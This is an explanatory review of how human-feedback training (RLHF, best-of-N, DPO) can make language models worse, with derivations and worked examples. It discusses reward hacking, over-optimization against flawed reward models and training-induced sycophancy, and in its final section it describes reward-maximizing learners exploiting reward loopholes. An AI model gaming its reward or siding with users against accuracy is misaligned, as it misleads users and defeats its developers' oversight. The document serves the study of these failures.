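# When human feedback makes a model worse

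## How human feedback changes a model, and what counts as worse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Tens of thousands of these picks can turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, and since 2022 developers have used some version of this process on most chat assistants. It usually works, but in a number of known cases the model becomes less truthful, less varied, less well calibrated (its confidence matches its accuracy less closely), or worse at what the raters were judging. To tell when that happens, we need to know what the training does to the model and which other model to compare the result with.

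### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text. This teaches it to continue a document plausibly, which isn't the same as answering a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog and replied with three more writing assignments.

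In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses and the model trains to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and about 40 contractors for all its labeling. A preference comparison only requires people to recognize the better of two responses, not to write an ideal one. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and every pair within a ranking counted as one comparison. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparison data was noisy.

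The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will pick each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The reward model is a language model modified to output a score instead of the next token, and training adjusts it until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The InstructGPT reward models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time when tested on labelers whose choices were not used in training. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum for this accuracy between 60 and 75%.

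The raters take no further part after this point. The next stage raises the reward model's score (the learned reward), but the designers want to raise the true value, the quality they care about. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the score as at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs.

In RLHF proper, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this would exploit every quirk of the reward model. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model's distribution over responses just before this stage:

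average learned reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the distribution has moved. β is the optimization pressure, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for moving. Many papers use β for the penalty coefficient itself, which is 1/β here, so InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to a β of 50.

If training could solve this problem perfectly, the answer would have a simple form. For each prompt, take every response's base probability, multiply it by exp(β × learned reward), and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1 again:

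new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. A is a careful answer with base probability 0.8 and learned reward 0, and B is a breezier one with base probability 0.2 and learned reward 1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, so B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40. It reaches 0.65 at β = 2 and 0.97 at β = 5. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is actually better, so if A is better, the model gets worse, and a larger β makes it worse still. A response with base probability zero stays at zero, because this kind of feedback only reweights responses the model could already produce. When there are many possible responses, a trait becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with learned reward across the base policy's responses.

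Two shortcuts produce roughly the same result. One, best-of-N, draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the model's weights. In the example, best-of-4 returns B 59% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 97%. Lambert notes that best-of-N shifts the distribution much less than PPO does, as measured by KL divergence.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. Take logarithms in the ideal solution and rearrange, and the learned reward of a response equals (1/β) × log(new probability / base probability) plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. Put this into Bradley–Terry and the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the model, the base policy and the comparisons:

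loss = −log σ( (1/β) × [log(new/base) for the preferred response − log(new/base) for the rejected one] )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training the model to predict the raters' choices then replaces both earlier stages.

The ideal solution treats every prompt separately, so it changes nothing on a prompt where all responses earn the same reward. This is misleading because a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Training it to give friendlier advice may also change how it translates French, and the KL penalty does not measure that change unless the training set includes translation prompts.

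### Worse than what?

The obvious comparison is with the model before feedback. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax", the common name for general skills that a model loses in this kind of training, as the model's score on a general test suite before feedback minus its score after. But "before" can mean the raw pretrained model or the SFT model, and sometimes the final model is worse than one and better than the other.

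For somebody deciding whether to buy more labels, the relevant comparison is with the same model trained on fewer labels, much more than with the model before training. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' comparisons from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost an average of 5.4 points over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics when trained on all the harmlessness comparisons, but only 1.1 points when trained on a random 5% of them. The full set taught the preferences only slightly better, raising the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses by 8.7 points,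 against 7.0 with the random 5%.

A smaller dataset usually also means fewer training steps, so the number of labels may not be the cause. In a better-controlled comparison, Kim and colleagues split the data into equal fifths by how strongly the starting model already favored one response of each pair, weighting the two directions differently. Training on the fifth with the smallest gaps lowered general skill by 0.1 points, while training on the fifth with the largest gaps lowered it by 3.5, even though both had the same number of labels.

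A model can also be compared with the same model trained under less pressure. Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL penalty and had people rate the results. Ratings were best at β between 50 and 100. They were poor at a β of 0.5, presumably because the model had barely changed, and also poor with no penalty at all. Without the penalty, the model was worse than one trained on the same feedback under less pressure, whether or not it was better than the starting model. Over-optimization, where learned reward keeps rising while true value falls, means getting worse relative to this baseline.

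It also matters whether raters were judging the quality that got worse. If they wanted helpful answers and the answers became less helpful, something went wrong with the labels, the reward model or the amount of optimization pressure. But training can also harm a property that nobody judged, even when every label is right. Lambert and Calandra point out that the reward model, the trained policy and the final evaluation are only loosely connected, so reward can climb while performance drops on tasks that the preference data never covered.

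DPO had both good and bad effects on Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a DPO stage that used no human raters. Its comparisons came from a heuristic, GPT-4.1 acting as judge, and synthetic conversations. The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled during DPO and stayed elevated through later training, although the data were neutral on sycophancy. Yet *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, found that a 7B model trained with DPO was a better starting point for further reinforcement learning than one trained only with SFT. The SFT model did not end up ahead on any test.

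### The InstructGPT results

Early evidence that human feedback improves the quality being judged was very strong. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the first group's tastes.

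InstructGPT was also generally more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

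The same paper reported losses on public language tests. These are the scores of the 175B models, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
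| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, whether a passage implies a claim (% correct) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The choice of "before" changes the story. Most of the DROP loss is already there in the SFT column, so blaming it on preference comparisons would be a mistake. The translation loss mostly appears with PPO. And in the 1.3B model, SQuADv2 fell from 52.0 to 36.9 with SFT and then recovered to 45.4 with PPO, which makes preference training look harmful or helpful depending on where one starts counting. (The subtraction is rough. OpenAI started its PPO runs from a more lightly trained SFT model than the one in the table.)

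Ouyang and colleagues tried to reverse these losses on the 1.3B model by raising the KL coefficient to 100 times its default, but the DROP and SQuADv2 scores still did not recover, and learned reward dropped sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked much better and changed labelers' preferences little. This is roughly what we would expect when a model uses the same weights for every task, because the KL penalty limits changes in its behavior on the training prompts, while the pretraining text limits changes elsewhere.

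### Does size protect a model?

A month later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reached a much more favorable conclusion. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons and averaged the results over seven tests, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Small models scored much worse after the training, declines the paper calls severe "alignment taxes". The 13B and 52B models improved when tested without worked examples and did about as well as before when tested with them. Small models also got worse at programming while large ones got better, even though the feedback contained hardly any code.

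According to the paper, crowdworkers had mostly been judging the output of 52B models, so the large models trained on comparisons of text much like their own, while the small models did not. This is a reason for caution, because any difference between the large and small models could come from their size, from the familiarity of the data, or from both.

InstructGPT's results don't follow a simple rule about model size either. On two tests, the largest model lost the most. From SFT to PPO, the translation score fell 5.7 points at 1.3B, 8.0 at 6B and 12.7 at 175B, while the SQuADv2 score rose 8.5 points at 1.3B and 0.9 at 6B but fell 14.0 at 175B. One possible reason is that OpenAI used a 6B reward model for every size. Another is that both tests score freely written text, where a chattier style loses points even if the content is right. Neither paper establishes the cause.

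### The losses in 2025 and 2026

Four years on, nobody seems to have repeated the size comparison properly. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how a range of risks change with scale, but it still relies mainly on Bai and colleagues and a 2021 study that used prompting for evidence of how the alignment tax depends on model size. Canale also points out that parameter count is an ambiguous measure of capability. This matters a good deal because the threshold of roughly 10 billion parameters comes from 2022 models.

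Recent 8B models behave differently from the small models of that year. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applied DPO to SFT-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Truthfulness, reasoning and especially instruction following improved. Coding scores fell slightly, as did grade-school arithmetic scores in one version, while scores on harder mathematics problems rose.

Kim and colleagues' results, on the other hand, show that a modern 8B model can still lose a lot, and that size explains little of the loss. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.4 points after training on human comparisons, while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.5 on the same data. Both models had already been through instruction training, so these losses come from a further round on somebody else's old data, which may harm a model more than what a developer would do in practice.

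An average can also hide where the damage is. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4B model with DPO plus a term that keeps the preferred responses likely, on 647 comparisons that people had no part in judging. In most of them the preferred response was a long analytical answer about a company filing, and the rejected one was a shortened copy that GPT-4o-mini had stripped of figures and dates. Yuan then tested three tasks with strict output formats, over eight training runs:

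- Extracting three fields from a filing changed by −0.55 points, which counts as no loss under a test that Yuan had registered in advance.
- Writing a structured call to a software tool lost 3.5 points.
- Sorting a query into one of five categories, by printing a bare label, lost 30.

What the training data covered doesn't explain why some tasks suffered more than others. Tool calls got somewhat worse even though the comparisons included them, while extraction held up without being included. Yuan suggests that tasks suffer more when their format is less like the long prose that the training favored. That is plausible for the bare labels, but three tasks on one model aren't enough to establish it.

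The same experiment shows that strict scoring can make a model look worse than it is. Partway through training, measured extraction accuracy fell to 62% because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When the scoring accepted both, accuracy was 99%. Some of the skill loss in older reports that rely on exact matching may be due to the same problem, but it would be hard to tell now how much.

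Size may still help with some properties. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared base and instruction-trained models of several sizes within the same families, using stories by professional writers as the reference. In the base models, the gap between model and human uncertainty was practically the same at every size. Training the models into assistants widened the gap, but less so in larger models. The comparison covers all training after pretraining, including SFT, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from training on preferences.

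## A rule for which traits training will strengthen

The measurements so far follow no simple pattern: preference training raised a skill in one model and lowered it in another. For the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, though, there is an exact formula for which traits become more common, and by how much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived it to explain why models become more sycophantic, but the derivation works for any trait. A trait here is anything that gives each response a number, such as its length, or 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. (Variety belongs to the whole distribution and not to a single response, so it needs a different version.)

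### The formula and its proof

The formula uses covariance. Cov(g, h) is the average of g × h minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when responses with above-average g also tend to have above-average h.

Fix one prompt. Write E₀ for an average over the base policy's responses and E_β for an average after training at pressure β. The ideal solution multiplies each base probability by exp(βr) and divides by Z, so

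E_β[g] = E₀[g × exp(βr)] / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(βr)]

Now subtract the starting average, E₀[g], and put everything over Z:

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g × exp(βr)] − E₀[g] × E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z

The part in brackets is a covariance, which gives the result:

change in the average of g = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

This involves no approximation. It holds for every β and for any learned reward, however bad.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is roughly β × Cov₀(g, r). For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is positive exactly when responses with the trait have a higher average learned reward than responses without it.

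At higher pressure the approximation breaks down, but the slope still has an exact form. Differentiating E₀[g × exp(βr)] / Z with the quotient rule gives E_β[g × r] − E_β[g] × E_β[r], so

slope of the average of g at pressure β = Cov_β(g, r)

This is the same covariance as before, but under the current policy instead of the base policy. A little more optimization pressure strengthens whichever traits correlate with high reward among the model's current responses, which may be quite different from the ones it gave at the start.

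If g is the learned reward, the slope is the variance of r, which is never negative. Average learned reward therefore can't fall as β rises, and a developer who watches only that number will never see over-optimization. If g is true value, the sign of Cov₀(true value, r) determines whether feedback helps or hurts at first.

Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect which traits training strengthens. Suppose coding questions get longer answers and higher scores than small talk. Length and reward then have a positive covariance over the whole dataset, but training won't make answers longer unless longer answers to the same question also score higher. The overall change in a trait is the average of its changes on each prompt, so a trait can rise on some prompts and fall on others with little net effect.

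### A worked example

Take a prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Base probability | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

This reward model is excellent by ordinary standards. When two responses sampled from the base policy differ in true value, it ranks them correctly 98% of the time. Its only error is giving the highest reward to a rare kind of bad response.

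Average true value is simply the probability of the good response:

0.49 × exp(β) / (0.50 + 0.49 × exp(β) + 0.01 × exp(3β))

| β | Poor | Good (= average true value) | Persuasive but wrong | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.370 | 0.597 | 0.033 | 0.70 |
| 1.07 | 0.229 | 0.656 | 0.115 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.444 | 0.495 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.108 | 0.887 | 2.77 |

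At first, training mostly replaces poor responses with good ones, but later it mostly replaces good responses with persuasive ones. The slope formula gives the exact point of the switch. Here Cov_β(true value, r) equals the probability of the good response times (1 − average learned reward), so true value rises as long as the average learned reward is below 1, the good response's own score. The average reaches 1 when exp(3β) = 25, or β = ln(25)/3 ≈ 1.07. After that, the good response scores below average, and raising β further makes it rarer. Beyond a β of about 1.89, the model is worse than it was before training.

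The weak-pressure approximation does well early on and then fails badly. The starting covariance is 0.235, which gives an average true value of 0.5135 at β = 0.1, and the exact figure is 0.5133. At β = 2 the approximation gives 0.96 when the true figure is 0.444. (These values of β aren't comparable with InstructGPT's 50. Only β × r enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.)

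Making the flaw rarer delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the persuasive response had a base probability of one in a million, and the good response gained the probability it lost, true value would peak at 0.98 when β is about 4.1, then fall toward zero as before. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal. Suppose every response with some trait scores 1, while nearly all other responses score 0 and a few score more than 1. If those other responses average below 1, the trait first becomes more common, but enough pressure always makes it less common again.

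For a yes-or-no trait, the exact formula can also be written simply in terms of odds. Training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among base responses with the trait and m₀ is the average among those without it. The corresponding change in probability contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the trait's base probability. Shapira and colleagues take this to mean that a base policy that is nearly certain of its answer is effectively safe from amplification, which is true at weak pressure but not in general. The persuasive response starts at 1%, where p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, but makes up 89% of the output at β = 3.

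### The version for best-of-N

Best-of-N has its own covariance formula. Let U(y) be the fraction of base responses whose learned reward is no higher than that of y. A response y wins if the other N − 1 draws all score below it, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Shapira and colleagues obtain

change in the average of g = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

Unlike the formula for β, which describes an ideal that training only approximates, this one describes what the method actually does. It assumes that no two draws have the same reward, so it doesn't apply directly to the three-response example, where the same response can come up twice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates the probabilities directly for a finite list of responses with distinct scores. The highest-scoring of N draws is the good response if every draw is good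 or poor and at least one is good, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.50^N.

Average true value is then 0.73 at N = 2, peaks at 0.926 at N = 6, and falls to 0.53 at N = 64. From N = 71 on, it is below the starting value of 0.49. The peak is far higher than the 0.656 that KL-penalized training reaches with the same rewards, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the persuasive response's reward were 1.1 instead of 3, best-of-N would give exactly the same results, while the peak under KL-penalized training would rise to about 0.96. The harm caused by a flaw in the reward model therefore depends on the method as well as on the flaw.

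### How many times can true value turn?

In the example true value rises and then falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that it can never do anything more complicated than turn once. They convert learned rewards to percentiles, so that the base policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then assume three things:

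- More pressure always moves probability toward higher learned reward. More exactly, take any two levels of pressure and divide each response's probability at the higher level by its probability at the lower one. This ratio must increase with learned reward.
- The rate at which a response's log-probability changes with pressure is a continuous and increasing function of its learned reward.
- True value is bounded and non-negative. (Adding a constant takes care of negative values.)

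Best-of-N and the ideal solution for β both satisfy the conditions on pressure. By the theorem, average true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

This is wrong as stated. If we add a fourth response to the example, an excellent one with a base probability of one in a million, a learned reward of 4 and a true value of 1, all the assumptions still hold. But average true value now has two turning points: it rises to about 0.66, falls to about 0.015 near β = 4.5, and then climbs again, reaching 0.69 at β = 10. The error is in the proof, where Khalaf and colleagues use a classical theorem about how often an average can change sign. The theorem applies to a fixed function, but theirs changes with the pressure.

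The repair is to require that true value, as a function of learned reward, itself turns at most once. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the careful version for best-of-N. Let Q(u) be the average true value of responses at percentile u of learned reward. Then

average true value at N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

and this average has no more turning points, as N grows, than Q has as u goes from 0 to 1. Best-of-N can smooth away bumps in Q but can't create new ones.

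A similar argument works for β. For any level c, average true value is above c when the sum of base probability × (true value − c) × exp(βr) over all responses is positive. By a version of Descartes' rule of signs, this sum changes sign no more often as β rises than (true value − c) does as r rises. If both change sign the same number of times, the signs come in the same order. So if true value rises and then falls as learned reward increases, the average can't go above c, then below it, then above it again. Because this holds for every c, the average can't fall and later recover. This result applies to a single prompt; when averaged over many prompts that peak at different pressures, true value can change direction several times.

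With at most one turn, four shapes are possible. Small changes to the three-response example produce all of them:

| Shape | Covariance of true value and reward at the base policy | The same covariance at high pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Positive | Positive | No persuasive response |
| Gain then loss | Positive | Negative | The original numbers |
| Loss then gain | Negative | Positive | True values reversed: 1, 0, 1 |
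| Immediate loss | Negative | Negative | Base probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |

Khalaf and colleagues call it "reward hacking" when true value rises and then falls during training, and "reward grokking" when it falls and then rises. Reward grokking could happen if short correct answers scored 0, padded answers with mistakes scored 1, and rare answers that were both thorough and correct scored 3. Average true value would start at 0.51, drop to 0.34, and rise to 0.89 by β = 3. A developer who trained only a little would conclude that the feedback was useless.

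The immediate loss in the table comes from a better base policy, which gives the good response 80% of the time instead of 49%. With the same reward model, true value falls to 0.51 at β = 1. Few poor responses are left to remove, so training mostly replaces good responses with persuasive ones. In this example, feedback helps at first only if poor responses are more than twice as common as persuasive ones. A reward model that improved one model may therefore harm a stronger one from the first step.

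This case also shows a problem with how Khalaf and colleagues sort the four shapes, which is by whether true value is rising or falling at the lowest and highest learned rewards. Here it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, so they would predict gain then loss. Their criterion for the opening direction works only if the policy under the least pressure produces only the lowest-scoring responses. Real training starts from the base policy, where the covariance over all its responses determines the opening direction.

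Wahi uses five possible responses and two reward functions to show that the effect of optimization depends heavily on which responses the reward model misjudges. Average true value is 0.31 before optimization. With a reward that overrates two rare, low-quality responses, KL-penalized optimization raises average true value to about 0.67 and then lowers it. With a reward that overrates the most common response, which is worthless, true value falls from the start. The covariance at the base policy, computed from Wahi's numbers, is +0.10 for the first reward and −0.03 for the second, so its sign correctly predicts the initial direction in both cases.

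### Which shape is common in practice?

Gui and colleagues tested 13 trained reward models on five tasks where correctness can be checked, giving 65 combinations, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start, the worst by 17.1 points at N = 32. The evidence of harm from the remaining two was weak.

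So steady gain, or at least no visible loss, was by far the most common result. This supports using best-of-N at moderate N, but 32 responses are too few to learn much about the extreme top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change average accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at N = 32. At N = 1,000, the same flaw could affect most of the selected responses. The tasks also have checkable answers, and reward models may not do as well on advice or essays.

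The size and pattern of a reward model's errors also affect the shape. Gui and colleagues study a simple case where learned reward equals true value plus random error, and true value has an upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, best-of-N keeps improving toward the best possible response. If extreme errors are somewhat more common (a Laplace distribution), improvement levels off. If they are much more common (a Student's t distribution), average true value eventually returns to where it started, because a very high score then mostly reflects a large positive error.

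Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. The top scores then come mostly from bad responses with large positive errors, and best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random. In simulations of this case, a reward model with a rank accuracy of 83% still produced a decline. On the real data, overall accuracy predicted failures about as well as looking at the top scores did, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that more pressure is safe.

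### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes the learned reward as given. It applies equally well to a reward model trained on a hundred comparisons and one trained on a million, but we can't use it to predict what either will learn. Shapira and colleagues do connect the learned reward to bias in raters' choices, but they assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. With limited data, the reward model also learns chance patterns in the sample, which affect the covariance as much as real preferences do.

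Measuring the covariance requires drawing responses from the base policy and establishing their true value, but the rare responses that matter most at high pressure may not appear in the sample. In the three-response example, a sample of 50 responses has a 61% chance of containing no persuasive ones. The measured covariance would then be positive at every β, and the forecast would be steady gain. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing N, which looks for the point where the slope reaches zero, also needs responses with known true values.

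Actual training doesn't reach the ideal solution either. PPO takes a limited number of steps on a network of limited capacity, so its final policy may differ from the one the formula describes in ways that a smaller β wouldn't reproduce. With DPO, the formula can become circular. Any trained model that can still produce every response the base policy could is the ideal solution for some reward, the one implicit in DPO's loss. The formula always holds for that reward, but nobody can calculate the reward until training is over, so the formula can't be used with it to predict what training will do.

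The formula's largest gap is generalization to new prompts. It predicts no change on prompts outside training, so it can't forecast side effects like InstructGPT's losses in translation. Shapira and colleagues face the same difficulty with their proposed remedy for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a user's false belief. In theory, the ideal penalty differs for every prompt and is just large enough to stop agreement from rising on it. They acknowledge that such penalties might generalize poorly, and suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This keeps agreement from rising on average across the prompts used to set the penalty, but agreement can still rise on some of them, and there is no guarantee for new prompts.

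## Learners that misread what people mean by their feedback

A learned reward is a program's interpretation of people's feedback. If the interpretation is right, feedback can't make the learner worse off on average, however noisy the raters are. The best-known proof is in I. J. Good's "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

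### Why free evidence shouldn't hurt

Good considered an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected utility (EU). Before acting, it can look at some free evidence. Whatever the evidence e turns out to be, the best action given e is at least as good, given e, as the action the agent would have taken without looking. Averaging over everything e could be gives

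average over e of [highest EU given e] ≥ highest EU without looking

Suppose a chatbot must give either a short answer or a long one, and there is a 60% chance that the user wants the short one. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice 0. Without feedback, the chatbot gives the short answer, for an expected value of 0.6. Now suppose it gets one label from a rater who is right 80% of the time. If the rater picks "short", the probability that the user wants the short answer rises to 86%. If the rater picks "long", the probability that the user wants the long answer rises to 73%. Following the label is best in both cases, and it raises the expected value to 0.8.

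A bad rater does no harm here. If the rater is right 55% of the time, the label "long" only raises the probability that "long" is right from 40% to 45%, so the chatbot ignores the label and still scores 0.6. If the rater is right 20% of the time, the chatbot does the opposite of what the label suggests and scores 0.8 again.

All of this depends on an accurate estimate of the rater's reliability. If the chatbot is built to assume the rater is right 80% of the time but the true figure is 55%, it follows every label and is right 55% of the time. That is worse than having no feedback, even though the rater is better than chance. The chatbot keeps following the labels because it calculates that doing so makes it right 80% of the time. This is misspecification, which means that the learner has a wrong built-in assumption about how people's judgments relate to what they value.

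Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, rejects the theorem as a general claim about free information because of what the proof presupposes. Training on human feedback may break the presuppositions in several ways:

- Looking must cost nothing and must not affect the outcome. Asking people what they want can change what they want.
- The learner's probabilities for how labels arise must be correct.
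- The learner must keep track of its uncertainty. A standard reward model is a single best fit, so a score based on three labels counts for as much in training as one based on three thousand.
- The learner must then choose by expected true value. RLHF chooses by learned reward instead.

Even with all of these in place, the guarantee is only about averages, and one unlucky label can still lead to a worse choice.

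### When obeying works better than inferring

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can obey each order, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on that estimate. If it has a correct model of the person and uses full Bayesian inference, a robot that acts on its estimate does, on average, at least as well as an obedient one at every step. This is much the same result as Good's. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by not taking orders literally, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

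Milli and colleagues gave simulated robots wrong models of a simulated person's preferences, which were weights on ten features of each action. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features still did better than a robot that always obeyed, because a robot can learn from enough orders that a feature doesn't matter. Robots whose models lacked some of the real features could do worse than if they had simply obeyed. They also disobeyed more often than a robot with the right model, even though they had less reason to.

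If a learner can't represent a feature that influences people's feedback, it has to ignore that influence or attribute it to something else. Suppose raters favor answers that cite sources, and these answers tend to be longer. A reward model that can detect length but not sources will give high scores to long answers, and training will produce padding. A modern reward model can detect almost any feature of the text, so this exact mistake is less likely now. But it still has no information about things outside the text, such as whether the rater opened the sources or was in a hurry.

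Getting the person's overall error rate wrong turned out to matter less. If the robot uses the best-fitting weights, assuming too much or too little noise multiplies every weight by the same number, and the best action stays the same. This doesn't hold for the full Bayesian robot, because the assumed noise affects how much it relies on the orders rather than its prior beliefs. In RLHF, best-of-N still gives the same answers, but in KL-penalized training, scaling up every reward has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, so misjudging the raters' noise changes how strongly training optimizes the reward.

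Noise that varies by topic is a bigger problem. The Bradley–Terry formula converts how consistently raters prefer an answer into how much more reward it gets. If raters pick the warmer of two answers 88% of the time, the learned reward gap is 2.0, and if they pick the more accurate one 62% of the time, it is 0.5. Raters may care more about accuracy but find it harder to judge. The learned reward will still be higher for a warm, inaccurate answer than for a cold, accurate one.

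Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. A robot using best-fitting weights should almost always agree with the first order, since some set of weights will nearly always make that order the best action. Their robot obeyed for ten rounds and checked how often the action it would have inferred from a single order matched that order. If the rate was well below 100%, it kept obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. This test would be hard to copy for a large reward model, which can fit so many patterns of choices that a bad fit is a much weaker sign of missing features.

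### Praise that people mean as a message

Those errors were simulated, but there is good evidence from real people that a very common interpretation of feedback is wrong. Reinforcement learning treats reward as a quantity to maximize. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people mean rewards that way when they teach.

Thirty-nine participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path up the left side and along the top of a nine-tile grid to a house, without entering the garden. After each step, participants responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). Most rewarded steps along the path and punished steps into the garden. However, a dog could go up the path, turn into the garden just before the house, and cut back to the start, collecting more in rewards than it lost in punishments. This six-step lap earned +1.20 on average,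 so a dog that only maximized its rewards would keep repeating it and never go into the house.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) extended the work and checked that participants weren't simply assuming that dogs hate scolding too much to endure it for a reward. They asked participants which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept. By the participants' own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would profit from repeating. Sixteen of them had rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so their dogs could have earned treats by pacing back and forth.

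In the most telling experiment, 180 people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Four of the six programs maximized total reward, and the other two treated each response as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path and could reliably teach the two evidence-based programs to enter the house, but the reward-maximizing ones tended to stay outside and exploit the path rewards. The teachers didn't cut those rewards in response. If anything, they gave slightly more to the programs that planned ahead and so exploited the rewards best.

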